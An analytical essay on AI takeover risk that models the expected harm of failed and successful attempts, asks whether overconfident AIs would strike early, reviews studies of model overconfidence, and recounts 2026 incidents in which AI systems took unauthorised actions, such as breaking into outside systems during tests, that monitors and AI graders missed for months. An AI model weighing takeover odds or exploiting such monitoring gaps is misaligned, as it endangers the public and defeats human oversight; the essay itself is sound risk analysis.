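If AIs make n attempts and each has a chance p of success, the expected harm is

n × [p × S + (1 − p) × F],

where S is the harm a successful attempt would do and F is the average harm of a failed one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose p is 1%, a success would do 1,000 units of harm and a failure would do 20. The expected harm of each attempt is then

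0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 20 = 10 + 19.8 = 29.8 units.

Failures account for about two thirds of this harm, although the average failure does only a fiftieth as much as a success. Most failures may be unlike that average. If 49 out of 50 failures did no harm and the fiftieth did as much as a success, the average would still be 20 units.

With these numbers, halving the chance of success would reduce the expected harm by only about 16%, while halving the damage from failures would reduce it by a third.

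The conclusion changes if success would be much worse. Someone who thinks a takeover would permanently end human control might set S at 100,000 units, and then failures would account for only 2% of the expected harm. Their share would also be 2% if S stayed at 1,000 but AIs had a 50% chance of winning. So failures matter most if AIs are unlikely to win and a takeover would not be vastly worse than a failed attempt.

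### Would an overconfident AI act first?

How many attempts AIs make depends on how likely they think they are to succeed, and they may be wrong. Some writers on AI risk expect that an AI that mistakenly believes it can take over the world will try before any AI exists that can.

Their main reason is that a capable AI may still misjudge its own abilities. It might become very good at swaying public opinion because it could see what worked and adjust, but it would have no such feedback on its theory of how a war against humanity would go.

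If several AIs prepare for a takeover independently, the most optimistic one could strike years too early. Suppose a successful takeover needs ten years of preparation, and each AI estimates that time with a typical error of three years. The first attempt would then come, on average, after about two and a half years with 100 AIs, five and a half with ten, and seven and a half with three.

The argument is weaker if only a few AIs want power, and it fails if AI improves so fast that a capable system appears before the overconfident ones have acted.

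In a 2025 essay on when AI would seek power, Carlsmith considers an AI that plots more carefully. He compares it to an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with stealing $10 million from her company. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and fears being caught. Carlsmith assumes that the AI would choose rationally from its own point of view. In an earlier version of the argument, he also assumed that it would judge its chances fairly well, but said that these assumptions could be relaxed.

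The assumption about judgement matters because an AI that overestimates its chances is harder to deter. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on as normal at 60. It should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. People could discourage it by improving its normal situation or by making failure worse. But if the AI believes its chance is 90% when it is really 1%, it will go ahead. Even if people lowered the value of failure to −200, the AI would expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 from trying, still more than 60.

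Carlsmith points out that an AI able to take over very easily could ignore the consequences of failure. An AI that wrongly believed takeover would be that easy would ignore them too.

### How well do AI models predict their own success?

Researchers have tested this by asking models to estimate their chances and then checking the results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming jobs. A model gained $1 if its program worked, lost $1 if it didn't, and could turn down any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one.

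All the models overestimated their chances of success, even after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more jobs and made more money. Others, such as GPT 4.1, hardly changed. Yet the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. These results fit Carlsmith's assumption about rational choice but not his assumption about good judgement.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge limits several current risks from AI systems with harmful aims, though they warn that this self-knowledge could improve rapidly. Their conclusion makes sense for plans that depend on choosing the right moment, but the same weakness could make failed attempts more common.

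Models also overestimate how likely their finished work is to be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models try to fix 100 software problems, then asked each model to estimate the chance that its own solutions were correct. The models' average estimates ranged from 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the solutions were correct. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate lowered the estimates by up to 15 percentage points.

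Consulting other models would not have helped much. Before starting, the three models predicted whether they would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

More capable models may be less overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, with two much smaller ones. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the smaller models by 22 to 41. If this pattern holds generally, the AIs most likely to attempt a takeover too early would also be among the least able. But Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell with ability among Claude models but not among GPT or Llama models.

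Overconfidence gets worse as tasks get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on the easiest ones. A takeover would be harder than anything in these tests.

All these tests used programming or reasoning problems with clear answers, and none included the leading models of late 2026. Developers could probably train models to be much less overconfident on such problems because they can check the answers, but they can't do that for a takeover. Human leaders are also poor examples of good judgement, as Lebow's work on wars shows.

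### Would a failed attempt serve as a warning?

If overconfident AIs act first, their failures might help people prepare for more capable ones. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security around the world. The 1986 Chernobyl accident turned several countries against nuclear power. Some sceptics of AI takeover therefore expect that one visible attack by an AI would lead to strict international limits, and that several attacks certainly would.

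A failure that serves as this kind of warning could prevent more harm than it causes. In the invented example above, a failure does 20 units of harm on average, and each further attempt has an expected harm of 29.8 units, so preventing even one later attempt would outweigh the harm of the failure. Defenders who learn from the failure would also lower the chance that later attempts succeed.

People might not learn that much from a failed attempt. A clumsy attack might persuade them that AI isn't a serious threat. The company responsible could call it a fault, fix the immediate cause and carry on. Governments might decide they need more powerful military AI to defend themselves. If AI were improving very quickly, they might not have time to agree on anything before the next attempt.

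People also learn most from disasters that happen to them. Taiwan suffered badly from SARS in 2003 and was well prepared when Covid-19 arrived in 2020, but many countries that had escaped SARS were not. An AI attack that harmed one country might not persuade the others to accept limits on AI.

A failure can't serve as a warning at all if nobody notices it.

### How quickly did companies notice misbehaviour in 2026?

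In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI systems did things that nobody had authorised, usually while working on a task or a test. These were not takeover attempts, but they give some idea of how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four it had just added all dated from June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI disclosed the most recent case, from 6 October, within ten days.

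The delays may be partly due to companies using AI to check other AI. In one of the June cases, the model grading an agent's work did not consistently treat the agent's misbehaviour as a problem. In the October case, the system that misbehaved was itself a grader.

Anthropic also missed an incident for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of such tests and found three cases. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some records. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else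 as serious.

These cases should have been fairly easy to find, since according to Anthropic the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not try to coordinate with other AIs and never tried to hide what they had done. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to hide its failures. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, says in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

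Even after a company notices an incident, the public may not hear about it. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled one episode as an ordinary security incident and disclosed it the next day. But it did not announce another, in which its agents posted on a disused wiki, until an outside report exposed it. OpenAI then said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In September, OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework.

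A European Union code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report other serious harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the months in which nobody had noticed the wiki incident.

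In response to the disclosures, OpenAI stopped its models from using the live internet during training and testing, and began monitoring more of their activity. In October Anthropic disclosed further unauthorised actions, some on US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the actions had minimal effects, but IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that they prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. This is modest evidence that even harmless failures can make people act.

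People would probably notice a real takeover attempt sooner, because it would do more damage. But an AI's early failures might be small, such as an unsuccessful attempt to copy itself to an outside server. Those failures would be the least harmful warnings, and the 2026 incidents suggest that people could easily miss them for months.
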